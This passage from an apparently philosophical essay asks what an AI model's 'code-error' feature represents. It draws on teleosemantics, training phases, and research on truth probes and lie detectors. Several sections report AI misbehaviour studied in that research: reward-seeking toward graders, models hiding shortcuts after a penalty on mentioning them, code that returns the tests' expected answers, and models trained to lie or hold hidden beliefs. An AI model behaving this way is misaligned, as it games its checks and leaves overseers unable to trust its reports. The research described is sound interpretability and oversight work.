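The usual reply is that two things that always occur together can still differ in what they contributed. Hearts both pump and thump, but only pumping caused hearts to spread. This rules out side effects, but it doesn't help us choose between two things that both contributed. In Neander's imaginary population of antelopes, a change in the shape of haemoglobin increases oxygen uptake, which lets them graze on higher ground, where the grass is richer, so they survive longer. Selection favours the change for all these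 effects. Likewise, frogs got fed by detecting small dark things.

Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, separates two versions of the problem. The horizontal version is the distal content problem, which Millikan's theory handles well because the light an insect reflects doesn't help explain how the tongue fed the frog. In the vertical version, the candidate contents are different properties of the same thing. The insect was nutritious, small and free of poison, and all of these properties helped. Artiga thinks Millikan's theory can't choose among them.

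The vertical version arises for code too. A single function may be broken, raise a particular error type and be the kind of code that reviewers complain about. Whether the feature is mistaken depends on which of these properties it represents. If it is active on an `add` function that subtracts, it is right if it represents "broken" and wrong if it represents "raises an error".

One response is to include in the content every condition that helped. Critics argue that Millikan's theory does this, so that the frog's cells represent something like "food that is not infected, with no crow nearby", since an infected fly or a hungry crow would have kept the frog from benefiting. She replies that a state can have such a specific content only if its producer is sensitive to signs of all these conditions, and the frog's visual system isn't.

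Language models can be sensitive to a great deal, so this reply may not rule out every over-specific content. For the jobs that involve predicting remarks, the over-specific content would be "a defect that somebody is going to mention". Millikan's reply excludes the second half if the network has no information about whether the reviewer will speak up, but not if the feature responds to the reviewer's record. The feature might then represent only defects that will draw a remark, rather than defects or remarks in general. In that case, it should be active only when the code is broken and the reviewer is talkative.

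The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another solution, from Manolo Martínez, on which the frog's state represents whatever natural kind explains why the helpful properties so often occur together. For the frog, that is a fly. For code, it would be a defect, because defects explain why undefined names, error messages, complaints and later corrections tend to appear in the same places. This is a good argument for the defect reading, but its strength depends on whether defects have enough in common to count as a natural kind. A misspelled name and a payment calculation that charges for one day too many share little except that both are wrong.

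Some philosophers simply accept that a frog's states have no single determinate content, and the same could be true of a network's.

### Swampman and copied weights

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined particles in a swamp coming together by chance to form an exact physical replica of him. This replica, Swampman, talks and acts just as Davidson would, but he has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything. If functions are selected effects, the parts of his brain have no functions, so on standard teleosemantic theories he has no beliefs, a conclusion many people find absurd.

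Language models allow a more exact version of the Swampman case, because their weights are numbers in a file. Imagine three identical files. Developers produced the first by training a model on a lot of text, and someone copied it to make the second. A random number generator produced the third, which matches the others by coincidence. Even for a tiny network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each, the chance of such a match is about one in 10⁴⁸¹⁶, so the third file is as fanciful as Swampman.

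A copy of a trained model has its weights because the original had them, and the original had them because of its training. The copy therefore differs from the duplicate in Davidson's story, which resembles him only by accident, even though nobody trained the copy. Most functions in biology belong to items that arose by some form of copying, and Millikan defines functions partly by what a type of thing did that led to its continued reproduction. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) adds that an item can derive a function from the function of whatever produced it. A code-error feature therefore keeps its content when a company downloads the model.

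Given the third file's call, `repeat("hello", -1)`, all three models have the same activations and produce the same output. If the feature represents defects, the first two models have misrepresented a harmless call. On the standard theories, the third model has represented nothing and so hasn't made a mistake. Probes and steering experiments can't reveal this difference because they measure only what the three models have in common. Anyone who accepts selected-effect functions must therefore count the training history as evidence about content, alongside what the network does now.

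Dretske tried to make this kind of result easier to accept with a story about a car. A storm in a junkyard happens to assemble a replica of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" never moves. Nobody designed the gauge to do anything, so it isn't failing to do anything, even though we might want to call it broken. Millikan and Neander also compared content to water. People in 1700 could easily imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but that was no guide to what water is. Papineau replies that teleosemantics describes what content is in the actual world, so an imaginary Swampman with beliefs is no counterexample.

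Other philosophers, such as Bence Nanay, drop the historical requirement. Nanay ties a trait's function to what it would contribute to the organism's fitness now. A similar account for networks could give all three files the same content. Critics have attacked Nanay's account of function, but it suits a company that wants an alarm, because the accidental file would catch the same bugs as the trained one. The company could also set its own standard for a false alarm, because it knows what it wants the alarm for.

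History plays a smaller role in Shea's theory, which counts learning, an organism's own survival and deliberate design as sources of function. Egan notes that Swampman's states can therefore begin to have content once he starts interacting with the world. A network with fixed weights doesn't learn in this way. But if engineers tested the accidental file, found that it caught bugs and decided to use it for that, their decision might give it a function.

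This raises a problem for ordinary copies too. Some philosophers hold that recent selection determines a trait's function, which is why a penguin's flippers are no longer for flying. Suppose that one company keeps its copy of a model because the code-error feature catches defects, while another keeps an identical copy because the same feature predicts which code will draw complaints. If these decisions count as selection, the feature could come to represent defects in one copy and likely complaints in the other, even though no weights have changed. A defender of teleosemantics could answer that keeping a whole model doesn't select for any particular feature inside it. That answer is less convincing if each company uses its copy only for that one purpose.

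## What training selected the feature to do

A company that keeps one copy of a model and deletes another is choosing between whole models. Training is much finer-grained. It adjusts every weight slightly after each batch of text, so it can strengthen one feature while weakening another. If a code-error feature has a function, it most likely got it from training, which suggests a direct argument for the mention reading:

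1. A feature represents whatever training selected it to carry information about.
2. Pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, rewards a model only for predicting text.
3. So pretraining selects features only for carrying information about text.
4. So a code-error feature represents a fact about text, namely that somebody is likely to mention an error.

Philosophers have mostly discussed a broader version of this argument, on which language models don't represent the world because they are trained only to predict the next word. Goldstein and Levinstein reject it in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). Mallory gives some support to the third step in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, which applies a theory like Millikan's to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words, and concludes that they describe the contexts in which words appear.

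Even if the first three steps are right, the fourth doesn't follow from them. One fact about text is that a variable name appears only once, which is what a feature represents on the text-cue reading. A defect is arguably a fact about text too, because a program is text. To support the mention reading in particular, the argument has to be about upcoming text and explain why remarks about defects matter more than everything else that might come next.

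### Prediction of text

The third step is also doubtful. Natural selection rewards a frog only for leaving descendants. If the reward determined what a brain state represents, every state in the frog's brain would represent descendants, and neither Millikan nor Neander thinks that. Catching flies is part of how a frog leaves descendants, and detecting defects may likewise be part of how a model predicts text.

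The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière develop this kind of reply in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026, first circulated in 2023). They argue that an internal state of a language model can be about something outside language if it carries information about that thing through some causal connection and was selected for carrying that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think the first condition is easy to meet, because people who live in the world write the training text, and so it carries information about the world. The connection is indirect, but they point out that people also learn about quarks and ancient cities from books and instruments. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts this chain but calls any reference that a model gets from it derivative. With code, the chain is sometimes shorter. When a Python session in the training text contains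 an error message, the interpreter printed it because the code failed, and nobody's beliefs about the code came in between.

For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from the ultimate functions it performs by predicting tokens. They argue that pretraining can create ultimate functions because descriptions far outnumber the situations they describe, so a model needs fewer parameters to track the situations than to memorise the descriptions.

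Suppose a model has to link 20 kinds of fault to 50 kinds of text that can follow a fault, such as an error message, a complaint in French or a corrected line. Learning every pairing separately would take 1,000 connections. If every fault instead activates one shared state that influences all 50 kinds of text, 70 connections are enough.

The efficiency argument explains why a network might have a general "something is wrong" state, but not what that state represents. If 45 of the 50 kinds of text are remarks, the model could also save connections with a state for "a remark is coming", which a reviewer's habits could also activate. So the argument gives us reason to expect both states in a large model, but we can't use it to determine which one a researcher has labelled "code error".

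Coelho Mollo and Millière also appeal to the information bottleneck principle, on which networks learn to keep roughly the information in their input that helps to predict the output and to discard the rest. Someone who favours the mention reading could use the same principle. Let *x* be the text so far and *y* all the text to come. An ideal summary *T* of this kind treats two texts alike exactly when they lead to the same predictions:

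*T*(*x*) = *T*(*x*′) if and only if *p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y* | *x*′)

Suppose the broken and the correct `add` are each in a file that nobody will run, edit or comment on again. The same text follows both, so *T* is the same for both and no longer contains information about the defect. The information in *T* therefore seems to be about future text after all.

But *y* includes much more than remarks. If `add` subtracts by mistake, `add(1, 2)` prints `-1`. Even if nobody comments on the mistake, *T* must distinguish this function from a correct one to predict the output. Real networks also only approximate *T*. To discard a defect that will never affect the text, a network would have to detect that the defect won't matter and then remove a signal it had already computed. Training puts little pressure on it to do so, because keeping the signal hardly affects the predictions.

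### The Othello model

*Emergent World Representations* (Li et al., 2022) gives the standard example of a model that learns more than its training objective specifies. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on transcripts of the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. The transcripts were lists of moves such as "E6", and the model got no information about the rules or the board. A disc can change colour many times, so the list doesn't directly show who holds a given square.

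*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the model to a crow outside a window that hears the players call out their moves but can't see the board. If the crow starts calling out legal moves, it has presumably been keeping track of the position.

The model did learn to make legal moves, and memorization alone doesn't explain this. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) recounts, Li and colleagues retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the possible games, and it still did well on positions from the missing part. Probes could also read the position from its activations. The first probes were small neural networks that might have computed part of the answer themselves, so Li and colleagues edited the activations to match a different position, and the model's predictions changed accordingly.

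Nanda and colleagues, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that linear probes could read the Othello board from the model's activations if they classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player about to move. Pushing the activations for one square from "yours" towards "mine" changed the model's predicted moves to fit the altered board. Yuan and Søgaard, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), trained seven other language models on Othello and concluded that all seven learned the board layout.

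All of this is evidence against inferring what a feature represents from what training rewards. Training rewarded the Othello model only for predicting moves, but some of its states are easiest to describe as representing squares on the board. Flipping one disc can make some moves legal and others illegal, so the state for that square doesn't correspond to any one prediction. You could describe the state by listing the moves it makes more or less likely in every position, but the list would be enormous and would leave out what its entries have in common.

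However, Othello has no equivalent of a defect that a reviewer leaves unmentioned. The moves fully determine the board, and every move in a transcript obeys the rules, so the text always matches the board. Like Jin and Rinard's experiment with Karel, these experiments show that a model can track something its training text never describes, but they don't show whether a model tracks a defect or the comment that usually follows it.

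### Is programming a formal domain?

Coelho Mollo and Millière's claim about pretraining is tentative, and they consider it most plausible in "formally constrained domains" such as board games. Board games have explicit rules, a fixed set of pieces and positions, and moves that are either legal or illegal. They expect ordinary text to provide the right kind of training signal only in limited areas.

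Python's rules determine the next token mainly where the text also shows what happened when the code ran, as terminal sessions and test logs do. The rules determine whether `add(1, 2)` raises an error, but they don't restrict what a programmer can type in the way that the rules of Othello restrict which move can come next in a transcript. After the misspelled `rihgt`, the file may continue with another function, just as it would if the spelling were correct.

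The pretraining argument is therefore strongest for faults that a machine reports, which include most of the faults that Templeton and colleagues found activating their feature in ordinary text. It is much weaker for the payment calculation that charges for one day too many. That calculation breaks no rule of Python, so a model would have to learn from reviews, bug reports and later corrections that such code is wrong. Since somebody mentions the defect in a review or bug report, only corrections that programmers make without comment would reward the model for detecting an unmentioned defect.

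*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, takes an even more skeptical view of pretraining. It argues that current models have trouble meeting the requirement of a suitable selection history, and that features in a model that has only been pretrained represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning which pieces of text tend to appear together.

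Applied to code, this gives a fourth candidate, in which the feature's activity on `rihgt` would represent something like "text of this kind tends to appear with error messages". Unlike the mention reading, this remains true if the reviewer in this conversation never comments. It also leaves very little room for the feature to be wrong. Calls like `repeat("hello", -1)` may well have appeared near error messages in the training text, and if so, the feature would be accurate when it is active on that call, even though the call runs without an error.

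The Othello results make me doubt this view.

Li and colleagues left some positions out of training, so the model had no record of which moves usually followed them. It could still have combined statistics about smaller patterns. But if those combined statistics give the right answer in new positions, and change correctly when an experimenter flips a disc, they are hard to distinguish from a representation of the board.

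### Approval by human raters

After pretraining, developers usually train a chatbot further on people's judgements of its answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider this their most straightforward case. In their example, judges compare pairs of answers and prefer the more truthful one, and training makes the preferred answers more likely. Internal states that help the model give true answers survive because they carry information about the world.

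Suppose a user asks whether the misspelled `add` will run. One answer is yes, and the other points out the typo. Judges who know Python prefer the second, so training favours a state that detects the typo. But that answer also mentions the defect. If users ask about bugs and judges like answers that find them, this phase strengthens the link between detecting a defect and mentioning it, which makes the two harder for a researcher to tell apart.

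*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues instead that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their ratings. For example, the Python expression `0.1 + 0.2 == 0.3` gives `False` because computers store these decimals only approximately. A rater who doesn't know this may mark down a model for correctly predicting `False`.

Training on judges' approval selects for tracking their beliefs instead of the facts only where their mistakes are predictable. Suppose judges compare 1,000 pairs of answers about code and choose the wrong one in 50. A model that always chooses the correct answer agrees with them 950 times. If the 50 mistakes are careless slips, nothing in the text predicts them, so the model can't do better by tracking what judges believe. But if all 50 come from the same misunderstanding of decimals, a model that learns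 this misunderstanding can agree with the judges more often.

The paper also argues that a system can be competent in ways that matter to the world without having states about the world, at least when it comes to understanding. If so, a model could be an excellent code reviewer even if its features represent only what people believe about code.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects to Coelho Mollo and Millière more fundamentally. Cojocariu grants that training is a kind of selection but asks "selection against what?" A frog whose detector misfires goes hungry, so the same world that its cells represent also selects them. A language model, by contrast, succeeds by producing text that people approve of. The raters are in contact with the world, but the model receives only a numerical score for its text, so its only connection to the world is through them.

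Cojocariu also distinguishes having a cause in the distant past from responding to something now. The frog's cells stop firing when the fly is taken away. A language model's states depend on text about the world. Cojocariu imagines settlers taking a model to Mars, where it still recommends stepping outside for fresh air. Its advice would change only after training on text the settlers had written.

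This second point is less convincing for code, because the program is in the prompt. If you correct the spelling of `rihgt`, you remove the defect that the feature was responding to, much like taking away the fly. There is still a counterpart to Mars, since a model trained only on text from the Python 2 era would treat `print "hello"` as correct after everyone had moved to Python 3. But a frog moved to a pond full of pellets would also keep making mistakes, and on Millikan's theory its cells would be misrepresenting the pellets, not failing to represent anything. None of this would fully satisfy Cojocariu, who holds that grounding requires an organism's own experience of the world.

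### Reward for passing tests

Developers also use reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The model writes a program, a grader runs tests on it, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like the ones that passed. The score depends on how the code runs, not on a rater's beliefs about it, so a program that crashes gets no reward even if reviewers would have approved it.

This phase favours states that help the model notice and repair defects in its own code. Such states are useful even if nobody comments on the defect, so this phase supports the defect reading more than the other two phases do.

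It also introduces another candidate, that the feature represents what the grader will report. Suppose the tests for the payment calculation check only that the amount is positive. The version that charges for an extra day passes and earns the full reward. Tracking the extra day doesn't increase the reward here, and may reduce it if the model tries to fix the error and breaks something else, whereas a state that tracks whether the grader will report a failure is useful every time. As with human judges, the difference matters only when the grader's mistakes are predictable, but gaps in a set of tests often are, especially if the model can read the tests.

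A grader's failure report is a machine's mention of a defect, so this candidate is a special case of the mention reading. It is also very close to the defect reading, because if a defect is an error or a failed test, and the grader correctly runs all the stated tests, a failing report and a defect nearly always occur together. A defect can still go unreported if the program fools the grader, or if it fails a test that the contract implies but nobody gave to the grader.

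There is some evidence that reinforcement learning makes models more responsive to graders. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI define a reward-seeker as a model that optimises for what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model should behave differently when those beliefs change. The researchers instil the beliefs by training the model further on invented documents.

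To test whether a model was trying to please its grader, Højmark and colleagues taught it that the grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Changing only its beliefs about the grader would not have been enough, because a model that learns the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python) to ordinary loops, and starts writing them, might be trying to please the grader or might have inferred that users prefer them. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and the later versions followed the grader's preferences more.

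This result is about behaviour, so it doesn't show what any particular feature represents. A model might still detect defects just as well while the grader's preferences influence its writing more. But the same method would work for a feature. An experimenter could teach one copy of a model that its grader fails any program with single-letter variable names and that users don't mind them. A second copy would learn that users hate such names and the grader ignores them. Both copies would then read a working program that uses the variable `x`. If the code-error feature becomes more active only in the first copy, it probably tracks the grader's report. If it becomes more active in both, it may track disapproval in general. If it stays inactive in both, that is some evidence that it represents defects.

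All these phases change the same weights, so a feature can form in one phase and survive the next for a different reason. Pretraining might produce a feature because it helps predict error messages, and reinforcement learning might then preserve it because it helps the model write programs that work. Measuring the feature in copies of the model saved after each phase would show whether its responses changed. Even if they didn't, philosophers could disagree about whether what it represents had changed, because later training would have given it a new use.

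### A penalty on mentioning shortcuts

Training could also make a model less likely to mention something without making it less likely to do it. Suppose a model often takes shortcuts and usually mentions them in the reasoning it writes before answering. Its developers want fewer shortcuts, so they penalise the model whenever its reasoning mentions one. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by continuing to take them without mentioning them.

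Before the penalty, a feature that represented taking a shortcut and one that represented being about to mention it would mostly be active at the same times. If the model then learned to take shortcuts silently, the first should be active without the second much more often. Researchers could look for features that respond to shortcuts in the model from before the penalty, then measure them in both versions of the model on shortcuts taken silently. A feature that represents the shortcut should be active in both versions, while one that represents the coming mention should be mostly inactive in both.

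The comparison would have to account for any change the penalty made to the features. It would also concern the model's own conduct, whereas a code-error feature responds to code written by anyone. The two overlap when the shortcut is in the code, for example when a model writes a function that returns the expected answers to the tests and fails on every other input.

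## Experiments that separate truth from what a speaker would say

A model that takes shortcuts without mentioning them has information that its text leaves out. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an Alignment Research Center report, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how developers could train a model to reveal such information. Other researchers then tested whether a direction in a model's activations represents what is true or what somebody would say. They studied statements rather than programs, but someone interpreting a code-error feature has to choose between nearly the same two interpretations.

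### The diamond and the camera

Christiano and colleagues invented an example in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and carries out a series whose predicted video looks good to people. Some videos look good only because a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. To predict such a video correctly, the AI presumably has to register the tampering internally. The researchers therefore imagine adding a second output, the reporter, which uses the AI's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

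People train the reporter on simple scenes where they are sure of the answer. The reporter might become a *direct translator*, which converts the AI's own information into human terms. For example, if the AI tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. Or the reporter might become a *human simulator*, which uses only the actions and the video to work out what a person would conclude, and gives that answer.

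The person judges simple scenes correctly, so both reporters fit the training data equally well. They disagree only later, when a fake is good enough to fool the person. Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse, because the simulator reproduces them and the translator doesn't, so training favours the simulator.

The direct translator corresponds to the defect reading, and the human simulator corresponds roughly to the mention reading. The second match is imperfect because the simulator gives what a person would believe, which can differ from what they would say. For example, a reviewer can notice a bug and approve the code anyway. An experiment that separates truth from what people believe may therefore not show whether a probe tracks what they would say.

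### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without human labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts from it, *x*⁺ with the answer "Yes" and *x*⁻ with the answer "No". Exactly one of them is true. The method trains a probe *p*, which gives each text a number between 0 and 1, to minimise

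(*p*(*x*⁺) + *p*(*x*⁻) − 1)² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))²

The first term pushes the two numbers to add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Burns and colleagues also subtracted the average activations of the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe couldn't succeed by detecting the last word.

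Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probes averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2 per cent, and probes trained with correct labels averaged 83.7 per cent. The method doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

They then tried to make truth and the model's output disagree by starting the prompt with several questions answered wrongly. This had little effect on most of the models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The probe's accuracy went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent, so it wasn't simply following the output. However, a prefix of *correct* answers affected the models similarly. The unusual prompt may have confused UnifiedQA rather than made it imitate a speaker who gets things wrong. If so, the experiment didn't separate truth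 from what such a speaker would say. The probe also stayed accurate only in the part of UnifiedQA that reads the question. In the part that writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the training objective can't single out truth. A probe can minimize the objective by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter *q*. The probe gives 1 to *x*⁺ and 0 to *x*⁻ when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two numbers always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so both terms of the objective are zero. The property the method finds in practice must therefore depend on which one is most prominent in the activations.

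Farquhar and colleagues showed this with film reviews, which the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla had to classify as positive or negative. When they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random, the probes' accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance, and many probes detected the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random, and the probes' answers matched Alice's opinion. Probes trained with labels worked well, so the activations still contained the information about the review.

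Farquhar and colleagues point out in a footnote that the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matches the one in the sentence about Alice. This text-cue reading is much simpler than the idea that the probes found a representation of Alice's beliefs. A counterpart of the mention reading also fits, because the prompt describes Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, so her opinion is what the next speaker is most likely to say.

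Another of their experiments removed the matching words. In the prompt, Alice correctly sorts short texts by topic, except for texts about companies, where she "always says the wrong answer" because she dislikes capitalism. The researchers gave the model a new text about a company, without Alice's answer. Almost half of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, predicted her wrong answer. Given her motive, Alice may well know the right answer, so these probes are better described as following what she would say than what she believes.

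A sparse autoencoder also learns without labels, and nothing in its training objective favours a feature for defects over one for expected complaints.

### Negated statements and likely text

Training a probe on labelled statements doesn't solve the problem by itself. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on the activations of LLaMA 30b, using thousands of statements labelled true or false, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" (false). The probes were right 81 to 83 per cent of the time on scientific facts, a topic they had not been trained on, but only 37 to 41 per cent of the time on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The second result is worse than guessing.

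A probe that ignored "not" completely would have been right on roughly 18 per cent of the negated facts, because nearly all of its correct answers on the original facts would have become wrong. The actual scores were between 18 per cent and chance. The probes were probably responding in part to whether the things in a sentence belong together, as the earth, the sun and orbiting do. Adding the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised the score on negated facts only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

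Levinstein and Herrmann also tried contrast-consistent search on pairs made of a statement and its negation. The probes came close to minimising the objective but were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time. In two of the three layers tested, the probes had learned to detect which statement contained the negation, even though the researchers had subtracted the averages to prevent this.

More varied training data could fix the trouble with "not", but Levinstein and Herrmann describe a problem that more data of the same kind can't fix. Researchers can label a statement only if they are sure whether it is true, and most people usually agree on such statements. A probe that detects what is "commonly believed", "asserted in textbooks" or "believed by person X" could therefore match the labels as well as one that detects truth. If some labels are wrong, it could even match them better.

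*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) considered another explanation, the likelihood of the text. Because a language model predicts text, a truth direction might only separate probable sentences from improbable ones. For plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", truth is strongly correlated with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the sentence (*r* = 0.85). For negated statements the correlation is negative, at −0.63 for statements about cities and −0.89 for translations from Spanish. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model still gives France the highest probability of any country, so the most likely sentence is false.

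Marks and Tegmark trained some probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text, using passages that stated no facts and ended in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely. These probes did well on ordinary translations, where likely sentences are usually true, but worse than chance on datasets where likely sentences are usually false. Probes trained on true and false statements generalized much better across subjects. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, those trained only on comparisons between numbers classified more than 95 per cent of the translations correctly. This is good evidence that the models represent something about truth beyond the likelihood of the text.

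In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements about cities are separated along one direction, and their negations are separated along the same direction with true and false reversed. We would expect this from a feature that represents close association, since Paris and France are associated whether or not the sentence contains "not". In later layers, true and false are ordered the same way for both sets. A code-error feature could develop similarly, with early layers representing that a name is odd and later layers representing whether the oddity breaks anything.

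Marks and Tegmark also added these directions to the models' activations for false statements about Spanish words and checked whether the models then labeled the statements true. They scored the effect so that 0 meant no change and 1 meant that the model was as confident as it was about true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85. A direction from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70, although it predicted truth poorly elsewhere. Truth and likelihood are highly correlated in this set of statements (*r* = 0.95), so a large effect here doesn't show which of the two a direction represents.

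The experiments did not separate truth from common belief, because the researchers' own sets contained only uncontroversial statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions only in more capable models, and similarly concluded that the probes probably capture the overlap between fact and widely accepted belief.

### Models trained to answer falsely

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained a clearer conflict between truth and output into language models. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so the model should answer "False" to 12 + 35 = 57 for Alice and "True"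 for Bob.

The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts, where the model's upcoming answer is the correct one, and tested them on Bob's. The best kind of probe recovered 89 per cent of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. When they trained it only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75 per cent. Its AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.53 for Bob's answers and a ceiling of 0.87 for correct ones. The probes worked best in the middle layers. In later layers they sometimes tracked the model's output instead of the correct answer.

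These probes clearly did more than predict the next word. But Alice is always right in this experiment, so "the correct answer" and "what Alice would say" are the same label. A network could compute Alice's answer even while writing Bob's. Probes trained on *Bob's* answers didn't switch to the model's output on Alice's prompts either, which would make sense if the network computes both answers whoever is speaking. To rule this out, the experiment would need to include questions that Alice gets wrong.

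Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, analysed what goes wrong when a probe's training data contain no conflict. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, and the model should tell it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival:

| Listener | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

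In the ally rows, the last two columns are identical, so a probe trained only on allies to predict the bit is the same as one trained to predict the answer. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". In the rival rows, the columns are opposites, so a probe's AUC for the answer is one minus its AUC for the bit.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards for playing the game until it gave a false answer in every rival test. A probe trained on allies alone then had an AUC of 0.006 for the bit in the final layer, so it ranked nearly every case backwards. A probe trained on both allies and rivals had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that the information was still there, although this probe also had about twice as many training examples. Someone who had called the first probe a truth probe might have concluded from its score that the model had stopped representing the truth or was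 hiding it. Because the prompt states the bit outright, the second probe may just have read a stored copy of it, which is much easier than detecting a fault in a program.

Jayabahu's ally-only probes tracked the model's answer, whereas Mallen and colleagues' Alice-only probes mostly tracked the truth. Layer depth may explain most of the difference. In the models Jayabahu plotted, the ally-only probes that failed in the final layer had ranked rival cases perfectly in earlier layers. Similarly, in UnifiedQA the misleading prefix affected the probe only in the part of the network that generates the answer. The code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet comes from the middle layer, which slightly favours the defect reading, but the layer at which a network begins to form its output could differ between models and tasks.

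High accuracy on ordinary cases does not rule out this problem. Using one version of the prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that were both perfect on ally cases. On the same rival cases, one probe predicted the bit with an AUC of 0.986 and the other with an AUC of 0.080.

### Characters, invented worlds and hidden beliefs

More recent experiments have used fuller characters than Alice and Bob, who are little more than names, and truth probes have done poorly in them. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models playing people whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested eight probes from earlier work, and many failed, especially at telling correct from incorrect answers when the same character gave both. That comparison matters most because a probe that only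 detects the conspiracy theorist's prompt can still separate that character's falsehoods from an ordinary assistant's true answers.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) offers some evidence that a model can represent a character's view separately from the truth. It compared claims that people in a past era believed with claims they would have rejected. The direction that separates these two groups is almost at right angles to the truth direction, but two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also almost at right angles. The finding shows that the two directions differ, but not that the truth direction represents truth. The paper warns that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead.

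Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes the proposition that a system represents from the attitude it takes to it. The same proposition might be something the system believes, a goal or a mere supposition. A model playing a flat-earther could be supposing, for the length of the conversation, that the earth is flat, and a probe that responds to this supposition is not necessarily wrong about what the model believes.

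Training can also change what a truth direction responds to. *Social Priors* (2026) took a direction from Qwen3-32B, based on statements about cities and Spanish words, and applied it unchanged to copies of the model, each fine-tuned on text about one of four "worlds". Negating a claim should lower its score on a truth direction if the model accepts the claim, and raise it if the model rejects the claim. In all 12 cases that the researchers could test, negation lowered the scores for claims about the copy's own world and raised them for claims about the other three. The direction thus seems to follow what each copy has learned to accept, whether or not it is true. But fine-tuning also changes what each copy would say about its world, so the direction could be following that instead.

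The same ambiguity arises within a single conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on the first turn of conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and kept it fixed as the user replied. The probe's reading moved with the answer the model settled on. If the model gives up a correct answer because a user objects, a probe like this will not reliably keep indicating that answer.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, is the largest recent comparison of lie detectors. It covered 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When a prompt told the models to lie, detectors worked better on the more capable ones. Cooney also trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, and checked those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models. A judge that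 read the written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs were visible there. Cooney concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

So researchers can often recover the truth from a model's activations when its output is false, at least if they know the right answers and train the probe on some cases where the output contradicts the truth. They can't yet assume that a direction that works on ordinary cases will also track the truth in a new kind of conflict. A company makes that assumption if it tests a code-error feature on ordinary bug reports and then relies on it when a reviewer stays silent.

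### Labels from running the program

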